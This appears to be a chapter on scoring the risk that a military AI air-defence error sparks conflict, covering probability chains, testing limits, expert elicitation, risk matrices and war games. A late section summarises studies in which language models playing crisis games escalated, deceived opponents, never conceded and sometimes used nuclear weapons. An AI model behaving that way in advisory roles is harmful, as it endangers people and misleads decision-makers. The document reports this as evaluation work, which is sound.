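One unmeasured input therefore moves the risk across three bands. The risk in the last row is slightly too low, because at that rate Alder might make several wrong attacks, and the calculation counts only one chance for Birch to retaliate. If each wrong attack had its own 3% chance of leading to sustained conflict, the total would be about 3.0%, which is still in band 3.

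The planner could use the Patriot's rate in Iraq, about one friendly aircraft shot down per 20,000 sorties. In her chain, that rate gives a 0.15% chance of sustained conflict. But it is based on only two shootdowns, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. That range would put the chance of conflict between 0.02% and 0.5%. Alder's battery is also a different weapon, and many of the sorties in Iraq never came near a Patriot battery, which means the Patriot's rate per encounter was probably higher.

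The later steps are uncertain too, and they may depend on the first. Jamming and nervous commanders make a wrong attack more likely during a crisis, which is also when Birch is most likely to retaliate. Suppose retaliation in a crisis is twice as likely as the planner assumed, and three times as likely to lead to sustained conflict. If wrong attacks happen almost entirely in crises, the middle row of the table rises from 0.3% to 1.7% and moves up a band. The National Academies recommend that analysts look for such dependencies and, ideally, quantify them.

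Even the number of encounters depends partly on Birch's choices. Once its pilots learn that the battery fires automatically, they may stay further away or fly closer to test it.

The chain is still useful because it shows the planner that she should investigate the wrong-attack rate first. The plausible values for that rate differ by a factor of a hundred, whereas raising the chance of retaliation from 30% to 40% would increase the result by only a third.

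### How many clean tests are enough

Alder could try to measure the wrong-attack rate by testing the battery. Suppose it runs *N* independent trials without a wrong attack. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᵖᴺ

If a system's failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* trials falls to 5% when *pN* is about 3. After *N* trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/*N*, a result known as the rule of three.

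To show that the rate of wrong attacks is below 1 in 100,000, Alder needs about 300,000 trials without one, which would take more than eight years at 100 trials a day. A single wrong attack would raise the number needed to about 470,000. The forty successful test flights in the invented hazard log for a ship's gun show only that the failure rate is below about 7%.

The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. After 1,000 clean trials, the limit is 3 in 1,000, so Alder still can't exclude any row of the planner's table. Those trials fall far short of proving that the weapon is very safe, but an official who treats the upper limit as the best estimate is being too pessimistic.

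The planner may not need 300,000 trials if she only wants to know which band to use. With her other inputs, the risk falls below band 3 once the wrong-attack rate is below about 1 in 2,500. Alder would need about 7,400 trials without a wrong attack to show that, and roughly 43,000 to reach the lowest band. These are still large numbers for tests with real aircraft, but they are much more manageable for a mixture of recorded flights and simulations.

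### Why peacetime tests may not represent war

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which people will use the weapon. Alder could replay one recorded flight 300,000 times and learn almost nothing, because the same software would respond to the same data in the same way.

Simulations can vary flight paths, weather and radar noise, but only within limits that engineers have thought of. The Patriot shot down the Tornado because several problems occurred together, and a test team might have tried them only one at a time.

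In war, the enemy also looks for conditions that the testers missed. Suppose that Alder never tests its battery under a particular kind of jamming, which Birch will use in 1% of wartime encounters. If the battery attacks wrongly in 1 out of 100 of those encounters, they alone add

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

to the overall rate, or 1 in 10,000. Alder could complete 300,000 clean trials without that jamming, conclude that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 and be wrong by a factor of ten.

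People behave differently in tests as well. A crew on a firing range knows it isn't under attack and may be better rested, so it is more likely to notice an error and stop the battery. Software updates also make earlier trials less reliable as evidence, because the new version may have a different error rate. Engineers can reuse those trials if they can show that the update didn't affect how the battery identifies targets, but they often can't show this for a trained image recogniser, because retraining it once can change many of its responses.

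Testing is still useful. A wrong attack in a peacetime trial is strong evidence of a problem, since conditions in war are usually harder. A clean record is weaker evidence, and the planner should trust it less the more the tests differ from the crisis in her scenario.

Forecasters of natural disasters have a milder version of this problem. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), by a committee of the US National Academies, points out that 50 to 100 years of river records can give only a very uncertain estimate of a thousand-year flood. Hydrologists can extend the record with traces that ancient floods left in the landscape. Even in well-developed risk assessments, uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10 or more is common. That much uncertainty could move a risk on the British register by one or two bands. Military AI has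 no comparable older evidence to draw on, and the planner's first input alone is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

### Asking experts

When records and tests don't provide enough evidence, planners use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting people's judgements as probabilities. The question has to be precise. An engineer can try to answer "In 100,000 encounters like these, how many wrong attacks would you expect from Alder's battery?", but "Is Alder's battery safe?" is too vague to be useful.

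In a careful exercise, the organisers first train the experts to express uncertainty as numbers. Each expert then works alone and gives a low figure, a high figure and then a best estimate, with reasons. The group discusses the differences, after which everyone may revise their figures privately. The organisers then combine the answers and record any remaining disagreement.

The record of expert forecasting is mixed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over about two decades. In 2005 he reported that, on average, the experts did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Weather forecasters do much better, partly because they find out the next day whether they were right. When they predict a 70% chance of rain, it rains on roughly 70% of those days. In later forecasting tournaments,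 Tetlock and his colleagues found that carefully selected people who trained, worked in teams and often updated their estimates could forecast political events well.

Most of those tournament questions had an answer within about a year, and few concerned extremely rare events. Nobody can check an engineer's estimates of 1-in-100,000 chances in the same way, because that would take hundreds of thousands of cases. A good record on ordinary questions is only a weak reason to trust her estimates of such rare events.

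Experts also share predictable biases. If the organiser mentions 1 in 100,000 as an example, answers tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A recent shootdown in the news makes another one seem more likely. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The engineers who built the battery may know it best but have the most to lose from a high estimate.

The National Research Council found some of these problems at the US Department of Homeland Security, which tried to consult the best terrorism experts but in practice used whoever was available. The council urged the department to record the experts' assumptions, preserve dissenting views and track how reliable their judgements proved. It also warned that asking experts to judge attacks that nobody has yet seen, or perhaps even imagined, adds more subjective assumptions.

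The committee was especially critical of false precision. Officials showed it an example, using made-up data for central Chicago, in which a security index rose from 52.48 to 68.78. They described the change as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". If each index is accurate only to within 20%, the first could really be 63 and the second 55, so security might have got worse. Another team said its software had passed "face validation", meaning that experts had seen no results that surprised them, or that the developers had adjusted the model when they did. This check can catch obvious mistakes, but it also removes any result that could have shown the experts were wrong.

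The way organisers combine answers matters too. Suppose three engineers give the three wrong-attack rates in the planner's table, and she considers each equally likely to be right. The average chance of sustained conflict is then

(0.03% + 0.29% + 1.90%) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.74%

The average falls in band 2, and about 86% of it comes from the most pessimistic engineer's estimate. If the planner publishes only the average, readers won't know that one engineer would put the risk in band 1 and another in band 3. She would probably learn more by asking the pessimist what he had seen than by adding a fourth expert to the panel.

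### Adversaries who change their plans

Attackers, unlike floods, may well choose the target with the weakest defences. American analysts faced this problem when assessing bioterrorism. The National Academies' 2008 review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, examines a government model built as an event tree, in which each branch has a probability. Some branches concern chance events involving weather or detection, but others concern the terrorists' own choices, such as which target to attack and which disease agent to use.

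In 2008, a National Academies committee advised the Department of Homeland Security to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries instead of assigning probabilities to their decisions. The committee also said that officials shouldn't base decisions on the department's bioterrorism risk model until they had corrected the model's faults. Two years later, the National Research Council found that the department's planned changes still relied on estimated probabilities for the adversary's decisions.

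The same problem could affect Alder. Suppose an armed group wants to feed false data to one of its two batteries. The northern battery is easier to fool, so an analyst assumes a 90% chance that the group will choose it, and a 10% chance that it will choose the southern one. The group would succeed 40% of the time in the north and 20% in the south, so its overall chance of success is

0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 38%

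Engineers then improve the northern battery and cut the group's chance of success there to 5%. If the analyst leaves the other figures alone, the overall chance falls to

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 6.5%

But a group that learns of the improvement will attack in the south and succeed 20% of the time. The analyst is right that the repair helps, but has underestimated the remaining danger by a factor of three. An estimate of 6.5% may also look low enough to justify spending nothing on the southern battery.

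Many American risk assessments multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence. The National Research Council judged this formula inadequate for calculating terrorism risk because the three factors affect one another. Britain's method for malicious risks, which combines intent, capability and vulnerability, could have the same weakness if officials estimate each factor separately. For example, vulnerability could change intent, because a hostile state that finds a flaw in a British weapon may become more willing to attack.

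Some estimates of the probability of an attack are still meaningful despite these objections. An intelligence analyst who has seen a group's orders and equipment can reasonably say that an attack is more likely this year than it was last year. But analysts go wrong if they treat such an estimate as fixed when deciding what to defend, because the attacker can respond to the defences. They can reduce this error by re-estimating the attacker's response to each proposed defence, or by asking a "red team" to play the attacker and look for the new weakest point. Game theory can help them work out the attacker's best move, but the result will mislead them if the real attacker has poor information or wants something they haven't considered.

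This also partly supports the British practice of assessing attacks over only two years. The committee noted that short-term models can use intelligence about an enemy's intent, but that planners making long-term investments should ask what they need to withstand and recover from many kinds of disruption. Cedar could use a two-year probability to decide when to put its batteries on alert, and a wider range of possible attacks to decide which batteries to buy.

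### A range, a word or one score

British officials attach confidence ratings to their likelihood and impact scores. The ratings reflect the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the result. Error bars in individual entries show this uncertainty, but the main matrix, which readers use to compare risks, shows only each risk's position.

Some entries give a wide range to show how uncertain the likelihood is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 entry on a widespread digital outage gives a likelihood of 1% to over 25%, which covers three of the five bands. An entry for the mistaken shootdown could do the same, with a range of 0.03% to 1.9%.

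A range like this reflects the uncertainty better than a single score, but it makes risks harder to rank. A minister choosing between flood barriers and radar specialists can't easily compare a flood in band 3 with a shootdown in bands 1 to 3. Departments might also give wide ranges to avoid blame, since a forecast of "between 0.03% and 1.9%" is hard to prove wrong.

Planners could give no number at all. The National Research Council said officials can't meaningfully combine the risks of terrorist attacks and natural disasters in one indicator, and advised the US Department of Homeland Security not to attempt a single assessment of all the risks it handled. It also cited a scientific advisory group's conclusion that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have never happened. The British register gives no public score for an attack on a NATO ally or a conventional attack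 on the UK mainland.

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, uses a qualitative assessment of the risk that deterrence will fail. Its staff update the assessment daily for each nuclear-armed adversary, and the commander sends the defence secretary a weekly summary. This approach can probably track a changing crisis better than a percentage that officials revise every few years. But the National Academies found in 2024 that the command's planning requirements left out minor conflicts, artificial intelligence and accidental nuclear launch. The assessment could therefore miss a small clash that began with an AI error.

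If the planner leaves out the number, ministers will still have to rank the risks to decide which measures to fund, and they may favour risks that have scores. Describing the likelihood in words alone would not help much, since "remote chance" covers every result in the planner's table.

The best compromise is probably to publish the range, name the input that contributes most to its width, and add a provisional score for ranking. Cedar's entry could give a range of 0.03% to 1.9%, list the unmeasured wrong-attack rate as the source of most of the uncertainty, and use band 2 with low confidence. Anyone who disagreed could then challenge a specific assumption, and officials would know which evidence to ask Alder for.

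Cedar may not need an exact probability to make a decision. Suppose that sustained conflict would cost it $10 billion, and that a $3 million scheme to share radar data and keep analysts on call at night would halve that loss. The scheme is worth its cost if the chance of conflict is above

$3 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.06%

The scheme would fail this test at the lowest wrong-attack rate but pass easily at the other two. The planner can therefore ask her experts whether the chance is above 0.06%, which is easier than estimating the chance itself. If the same analysts could also help after an accidental missile launch or a civil aviation disaster, it would be worth buying at an even lower probability.

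## Scoring impact and placing the risk on the matrix

Cedar's planner has put the mistaken shootdown in likelihood band 2, with low confidence. To compare it with floods and pandemics on a matrix, she also needs a single number for its impact. The shootdown kills people, raises fuel prices and strains an alliance, and no natural unit measures all three.

### Seven kinds of harm

British officials assess a risk's impact on seven dimensions. Human welfare covers deaths, injuries, illness, evacuation and shelter. The behavioural dimension covers public outrage and changes in how people act. Essential services include transport, energy, water, food and health care. Economic damage and environmental damage are separate dimensions, and security covers effects on the police, armed forces, borders and courts. The international dimension includes relations with other countries, breaches of international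 law and people who flee across borders.

Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 5. In the 2025 register, the UK government published three of the scales behind these scores:

| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
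| 5, catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The limits that Infosecurity Magazine reports for a "moderate" risk in the 2026 register match this table, so the scales have probably not changed.

The scales give each death more weight relative to money in large disasters than in small ones, a value judgement that officials may not have intended. This happens because each level of deaths is about five times the one below, while each level of cost is ten times. At the top of level 1, eight deaths score the same as a loss of £10 million, or £1.25 million per death. At the top of level 4, a thousand deaths score the same as £10 billion, or £10 million per death.

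Other dimensions are scored using verbal descriptions. The 2020 register, whose scale the Royal Academy of Engineering reproduces, put "significant" damage to relations with key allies at the highest level and "moderate" damage one level lower. People scoring the same dispute could easily disagree about which word fits.

### From seven scores to one

The planner scores the base version of her scenario as follows. The inputs are invented.

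| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 3 | Eight Cedar personnel die, and 12,000 citizens need help to shelter or leave |
| Behaviour | 2 | Some people hoard fuel |
| Essential services | 1 | A few areas run short of fuel for a day or two |
| Economy | 4 | Dearer fuel and lost trade cost billions |
| Environment | 1 | Slight pollution reaches Cedar's fishing waters |
| Security | 3 | Cedar's own batteries are less available while engineers check them |
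| International order | 5 | Two states fight, and Cedar falls out badly with Alder |

Even in the first row, the planner had to choose between two scores. Eight deaths would score only 1, but the 2020 register lists evacuating 5,000 people over three days as an example of level 3, so the planner used 3.

The mean of the seven scores is

(3 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 3 + 5) ÷ 7 ≈ 2.7

and the maximum is 5. The same event is "moderate" under one rule and "catastrophic" under the other. On the matrix in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, level 3 is the row for storms and drought, while level 5 is the row for a pandemic.

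It isn't clear which rule British officials use to combine the seven impact scores. In 2025 the government wrote that the scores "are then combined to provide a single overall impact score". The 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences across seven dimensions". That suggests officials take the maximum, but it would also fit an average that gives extra weight to the worst scores. They may have changed the rule, or they may only have described it more fully, since taking the maximum is one way to combine scores.

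The choice of score could decide whether the shootdown gets its own plan. Under the 2019 method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, risks with limited or moderate impact were covered by generic planning for common consequences. For less likely risks with a significant impact, officials had to judge whether a specific plan was necessary. A score of 3 would leave the shootdown to generic planning, which would probably cover evacuation flights but not radar analysts.

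Both rules have faults. With a plain mean, an event that killed 10,000 people at home and did no other damage would score 5 ÷ 7, or 0.7, which is less than "minor". The maximum avoids this, but it gives the same score to an event that is catastrophic on one dimension and an event that is catastrophic on all seven. It also relies heavily on one judgement. Cedar's 5 comes from international order, which is probably the hardest dimension to measure. If an expert panel lowered that score to 4, Cedar's overall score would fall a whole level under the maximum rule but only 0.1 under the mean.

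For emergency planning, the maximum score seems better, because an undamaged environment does not relieve a shortage of hospital beds. The planner should still print all seven scores so readers can see where the 5 came from.

### Twenty thousand deaths abroad

Suppose faulty targeting software leads a foreign army to kill 20,000 civilians in a distant war, but no British people die and trade hardly suffers. The British method mainly measures domestic harm, so an official might give the event 1 for behaviour because of protests, 1 for the economy, 2 for international order and 0 for everything else. The mean is 0.6 and the maximum is 2, the same level that an accident killing nine people in Britain would reach.

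An official could justify a higher international score, because that dimension includes violations of international law. But the examples published in 2020 measured damage to Britain's own relationships, and Britain might stay on good terms with the army responsible.

Such a low score could mislead a minister who is deciding whether to license an export of the same software or press for an international limit on its use. Officials could easily fix this by printing worldwide deaths beside the score. Cedar's entry would then show about 200 deaths, of which the welfare score counts eight.

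### A top band with no ceiling

The highest level for deaths starts just above 1,000 and never ends, which causes trouble for the worst military scenarios. Consider two invented events, both with deaths at home:

| | Missile exchange | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 3% | 0.3% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 45 | 3,000 |
| Likelihood band | 3 | 2 |
| Impact level | 5 | 5 |

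The missile exchange ranks above the nuclear war on the matrix because the two have the same impact score and the exchange is more likely. Yet the nuclear war has 67 times as many expected deaths, even though expected deaths are an average, and averages usually make rare disasters look too mild.

Officials could add levels above 5. If each level's upper limit were again five times the last, level 5 would end at 5,000 deaths, level 6 at 25,000, level 7 at 125,000 and level 8 at 625,000. A million deaths would fall in level 9, as would the 820,000 in Britain's old influenza scenario.

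Stopping the impact scale at 5 works for most entries in a civil register. Any event that kills more than a thousand people will occupy the whole of central government, so officials may gain little from finer distinctions when they decide who should respond. But the cap works badly for military AI, where much of the expert concern is about whether a small clash would stay small. A safeguard that stopped a war at 1,500 deaths instead of a million would not change the impact score.

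### Cox's criticism

Some of these problems would remain even with a better scale. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of the matrices that organisations use in areas such as terrorism and construction. He found little research on whether they improve decisions and identified four weaknesses.

The most basic problem with risk matrices is poor resolution. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. On the British scales, a 1% chance of 201 deaths and a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths can share a cell, although the expected deaths are about 2 and 50.

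A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. A 5.1% chance of 201 deaths falls in a higher likelihood band than a 4.9% chance of 1,000 deaths, and both have an impact score of 4. The lower-ranked risk has almost five times as many expected deaths.

Cox showed that when more severe risks are less likely, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. For example, a simple matrix might split likelihood at 50% and harm at 50 deaths, rating a risk "low" if both values are below these thresholds and "medium" if only one is.

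| Risk | Likelihood | Deaths | Expected deaths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 15 | 9 | Medium |
| B | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| C | 20% | 55 | 11 | Medium |

Someone who followed the ratings would always deal with A and C before B, even though B has the most expected deaths. Choosing the order at random would put B first a third of the time.

National registers probably have this pattern to some extent, because the worst disasters tend to be rare. But Cox's figures don't transfer directly to the British matrix. The blog Eight to Late (2009) works through his proof and notes that part of it assumes likelihoods and impacts are spread evenly over their ranges. British officials use bands that grow fivefold, and many of their risks are bunched at the unlikely end.

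The third weakness he identifies is that planners can't allocate money well by looking at the categories. With the middle estimate of likelihood, Cedar's $3 million scheme for sharing radar data would save about $14 million on average. But even half the original loss would be in the billions, so the economic score would stay at 4 and the risk wouldn't move on the matrix.

When consequences are uncertain, assessors have to judge severity subjectively, and two careful people can give the same risk opposite ratings. *Risk management* reviewed 30 oil-industry papers that recommended risk matrices. It lists centring bias, a tendency to avoid extreme scores, among the known faults of matrices. An official with almost no evidence about a foreign weapon may find a middle score of 3 the easiest to defend.

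### Averages of secret risks

Officials plot some sensitive risks as a group, to avoid revealing details that could help an attacker. The group's position on the matrix is the average of its members' likelihood and impact scores, which can be unlike the scores of any risk in the group. Suppose a group contains a frequent nuisance, with likelihood 5 and impact 1, and a rare catastrophe, with likelihood 1 and impact 5. Both averages are 3, so readers would prepare for a moderately likely, moderately harmful event.

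Averaging impact scores also understates harm because each level represents a multiple of the one below. If one attack would kill five people and another 5,000, they score 1 and 5. The average score of 3 represents 41–200 deaths, but the average death toll is about 2,500.

In the 2025 register, the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3. The register describes that score as an average of several scenarios, so a reader can't tell whether every kind of attack became less likely or one became much less likely while another became more likely. If the classified assessment contained a scenario for autonomous drones, officials could add it to such a group without visibly moving the group's point on the matrix. They could publish the highest impact score in each group as well as the average, which would reveal very little about any single target.

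### Disasters that happen together

The 2019 assessment scored only single events. Risk owners were asked to name two kinds of connection between risks, but not to score them. Linked risks share a cause, or one causes the other, as when a storm leads to a flood. Compound risks have separate causes but make each other worse, as when heavy snow arrives during a fuel shortage. The 2026 register includes linked scenarios, so officials may now be scoring some combinations.

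The shootdown would start several emergencies in the same week. Ships would avoid the strait, thousands of citizens would need to come home, and Birch might launch cyberattacks. Suppose that a fuel disruption and a mass evacuation each have a 3% chance. If they were unrelated, the chance of both would be

0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%

which is in the lowest band. If a crisis in the strait were the usual cause of both, the chance could be close to 3%, two bands higher.

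The combined harm from two risks may not equal the sum of their separate harms. Evacuation flights need fuel, so the fuel planner and the evacuation planner could each have a sound plan that relies on the same reserve. If the matrix shows their risks as two dots, each rated "moderate", neither planner would have a reason to check whether the other is counting on that reserve.

### Why officials keep the matrix

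Despite these faults, people who run risk workshops tend to like matrices. Talbot (2018), a practitioner, argues that they can be very effective for getting timely results from a group and presenting data, though he concedes that biased or inexperienced users can produce misleading ratings. In a separate reply to Cox, Talbot objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example, and that it groups probabilities without defining each level of likelihood. Better definitions would reduce disagreement between assessors, but they wouldn't prevent the ranking errors, which result from dividing continuous quantities into cells.

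A stronger defence of the matrix is that many planners use it to start a conversation. The planner has to explain why the impact on international order deserves a 5, a diplomat disagrees, and they discover that nobody has asked Alder what it would do. They could have had this conversation without a matrix, but officials from a dozen departments need a common format, and the matrix fits on one page.

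That defence supports less than the government claims. The UK government says its consistent scales allow users "to compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions", but Cox disputes that matrices allow accurate comparison. New military technology raises a further danger. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people recommend matrices especially when they have little or no data, and a risk scored that way looks as reliable on the grid as one based on a century of flood records.

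Evidence on whether readers understand matrices is mixed. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people, using the British register as their model. They described hypothetical flood risks in a short text or on a matrix, then asked questions such as which of two measures had reduced a risk more. People did not always understand the matrices better than the text. They understood the matrices better when the labels rose in the same way as the quantities, as in 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Making the cells larger towards the top right also seemed to help, though the evidence for this was weaker.

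The 2025 register has growing cells but still numbers its levels from 1 to 5, so the government has adopted the less well supported of the two improvements. Relabelling the axes would take almost no effort. Sutherland and colleagues also observed that most theoretical criticism, including Cox's, concerns matrices with numbers on both axes, and that researchers have paid little attention to mixed ones like Britain's.

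### Other ways to show the risk

Cedar's planner could replace her single point with Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. She would keep the chain of probabilities from her likelihood estimate, in which every wrong attack kills the jet's crew of two. She would also assume that one in ten sustained conflicts grows into the scenario's worse version, with 5,000 deaths.

| Deaths of all nationalities | Middle estimate over five years | Range |
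|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 9.5% | 1.0–63% |
| At least 200 | 0.29% | 0.03–1.9% |
| At least 5,000 | 0.03% | 0.003–0.19% |

The curve has no top band, so she could add a row for a million deaths without changing anything else. It also includes the small incidents that the base scenario leaves out. But each new row needs its own probability estimate, and these estimates become less reliable as the number of deaths increases. The range in the table comes from the wrong-attack rate alone, so the true uncertainty is wider.

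Readers may struggle with the graph too, since a curve that runs from two deaths to a million needs logarithmic scales on both axes. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted such graphs, compared with 93% for graphs with ordinary scales. A table of three or four rows would probably serve ministers better.

Another option is to take the most extreme outcomes off the matrix and consider them separately. The UK Government already does some of this through catastrophic risk boards, which the Cabinet Office runs jointly with lead departments. Under proposed recommendations on the website of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials would go further and stop ranking risks by likelihood once they had judged them plausible, paying particular attention to those with a high impact.

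This would keep an accidental nuclear war from being displaced by a more frequent, much smaller disaster. It would also make the plausibility test decisive, and people can tell a plausible story about almost anything, so the boards would need a firm rule for admission. For example, they could require a complete causal pathway in which each step has happened before or has support from tests.

The Royal Academy of Engineering proposed plotting impact against preparedness instead of likelihood. The shootdown would then appear as several problems of different urgency. Cedar may be well prepared to evacuate citizens but completely unprepared to interpret radar data at night, and it can learn this without knowing the wrong-attack rate. The Academy tried the approach on a flooding scenario with people from the environment department and other bodies. It accepted that likelihood is still useful for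 natural hazards and for any capability that takes a long time to build, which would include most air defences. It also warned that preparations for a risk could lose their funding because good preparation made the risk look safe.

None of these methods deals with events that set off one another. For such events, the Academy recommends a map of linked risks, which people from different departments can draw in a workshop. Cedar's map would have arrows from the shootdown to the fuel disruption, the evacuation and the cyberattack, and another from the fuel disruption to the evacuation flights. The Academy acknowledges that putting numbers on such links is very difficult. Even without numbers, the arrow between fuel and flights would show the two planners that they are counting on the same reserve.

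## Testing the scenarios and preparing for them

Cedar's planner now has an entry with three versions, a provisional likelihood and seven impact scores. In all three versions, Alder and Birch do only what she thought they might do. A war game, a simulated conflict in which other people decide what Alder and Birch do, can reveal what she left out.

### What a war game can find

Suppose one team plays Cedar, another Alder and a third Birch, while an umpire announces the result of each decision. After the shootdown, Alder asks Cedar to confirm that it was an accident. Cedar's team agrees at once, then discovers that the radar recording is secret and that the only minister who can release it is on a plane. The planner had listed the analysts but forgotten the permission. Birch's team might also surprise her, for example by inviting journalists to the wreckage before Alder has announced anything.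 The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials around 1960, often pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them.

The planner can't use a game to estimate how often the real Birch would retaliate. If Birch's team retaliates in four games out of six, the 95% confidence interval for the retaliation rate runs from 22% to 96%. More games would narrow the interval, but it would still describe only how these players behave under these rules. Players know that nobody will die, and organisers start in the middle of a crisis because simulating a quiet week would waste the players' time. The planner should use the game to correct her scenario, but not to change the likelihood score.

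RAND, an American research organisation, ran an early game about military AI, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020). Players commanded autonomous forces in a future crisis in East Asia and could change how much those forces did by themselves. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also chose more autonomous settings to signal resolve. These results come from a single exploratory game, so they are ideas to investigate further.

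In Cedar's entry, the planner had assumed that Alder set its battery to fire automatically because it feared a missile attack. If Alder also did it to signal determination, its leaders may be reluctant to switch back, and a rule that cancels the setting after a few hours would meet political resistance.

### Crisis games played by language models

Researchers can run far more games if language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, take the players' places. Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model govern eight invented countries. On each of 14 simulated days, the copies chose from 27 actions that ranged from talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The games began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. With five models and ten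 games for each starting point, that made

5 × 3 × 10 = 150 games

All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." An armed force would be unlikely to choose that version. The researchers scored escalation on their own scale, which gave a nuclear strike 60 points and military posturing 4, so the average scores depend partly on those weights.

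That study had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave teams drawn from 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then put the same decisions to language models. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the researchers asked a model to simulate the discussion within a team, the simulated players were far too polite. Telling the model that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the outcome. This is a serious fault in a substitute for human players, because disagreement between players is one of the main things a war game can reveal.

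Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies, so the results describe models that are no longer current. Later work suggests that the choice of model and the instructions it receives matter a great deal. Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, and some models recommended escalation much more often than others. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused the design of an earlier war game and substantially reduced escalation with two simple interventions that required no retraining. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature. Their result weakens any claim that language models are bound to escalate, but it also means that a small change in instructions could make a safe model more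 dangerous.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the rules included accidents that made some actions more violent than the model had chosen. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the violence.

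The 95% rate represents 20 of 21 games, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to almost 100%. These figures don't measure the chance of nuclear war in a real crisis. The models played only one another, so the games don't show whether people under the same rules would have done better. Models also learn from a great deal of fiction and strategic theory in which crises end in nuclear war, and they may have treated the exercise as a story. Two of the three models were not their developers' strongest even when the games were played.

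These results are still a good reason to test advisory software before relying on it. Payne's models were capable planners that tried to deceive each other and anticipated each other's moves, yet none accepted a loss. Alder should run the exact version it plans to use, with its own instructions, through several crises in which the best move is to apologise, so that its staff know before a jet goes down whether the software ever suggests an apology. They would have to repeat the test after every update.

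### Turning an entry into preparedness

The entry for the shootdown lists evacuation flights, but nobody can buy or practise "evacuation flights" until someone says how many. Suppose 7,200 of the 12,000 Cedar citizens in Alder want to leave, and each aircraft carries 180:

7,200 ÷ 180 = 40 flights

Alder's main airport is closed for the first three days. If it can then handle ten of these flights a day, the last passengers leave on day seven of a ten-day conflict. Cedar therefore also needs food, shelter and medicine for thousands of waiting people, which a planner who only counts seats will miss.

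Cedar won't keep 40 aircraft just for this event, because a hurricane or a volcanic eruption abroad could also strand its citizens. Planners therefore prepare for consequences that different disasters share. If the hurricane would require 20 flights and the eruption 30, Cedar needs arrangements for 40, the largest of the three figures, as long as only one disaster happens at a time. If two could coincide, it has to add their flights together. The UK government advises infrastructure operators to consider how their emergency plans would work if, for example, power and water failed at the same time. It also keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams that can help whatever the cause.

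A recent distant conflict has affected Britain in ways like those described in Cedar's entry. In its progress report of July 2026, the Cabinet Office said that the conflict in the Middle East would keep energy costs high because the Strait of Hormuz had closed and energy facilities had been damaged. Those costs were raising the price of other critical goods. The conflict is evidence of what an accidental war near a strait would do, even if autonomous weapons did not cause it.

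Governments then have to check whether the capabilities exist. British officials use an internal National Capabilities Assessment to compare their preparedness with the reasonable worst-case scenarios. In 2026, for the first time, they set up a dedicated team to challenge the assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science, and held sessions on all 23 response capabilities. The Cabinet Office reports that the government is now dealing with the systemic problems the team found, but doesn't describe them. Officials have also assessed Local Resilience Forums on evacuation and shelter, fuel disruption, telecommunications and other capabilities. A similar check in Cedar could find a shortage of evacuation flights, but it would probably miss the radar analysts, because no local body would consider them part of its job.

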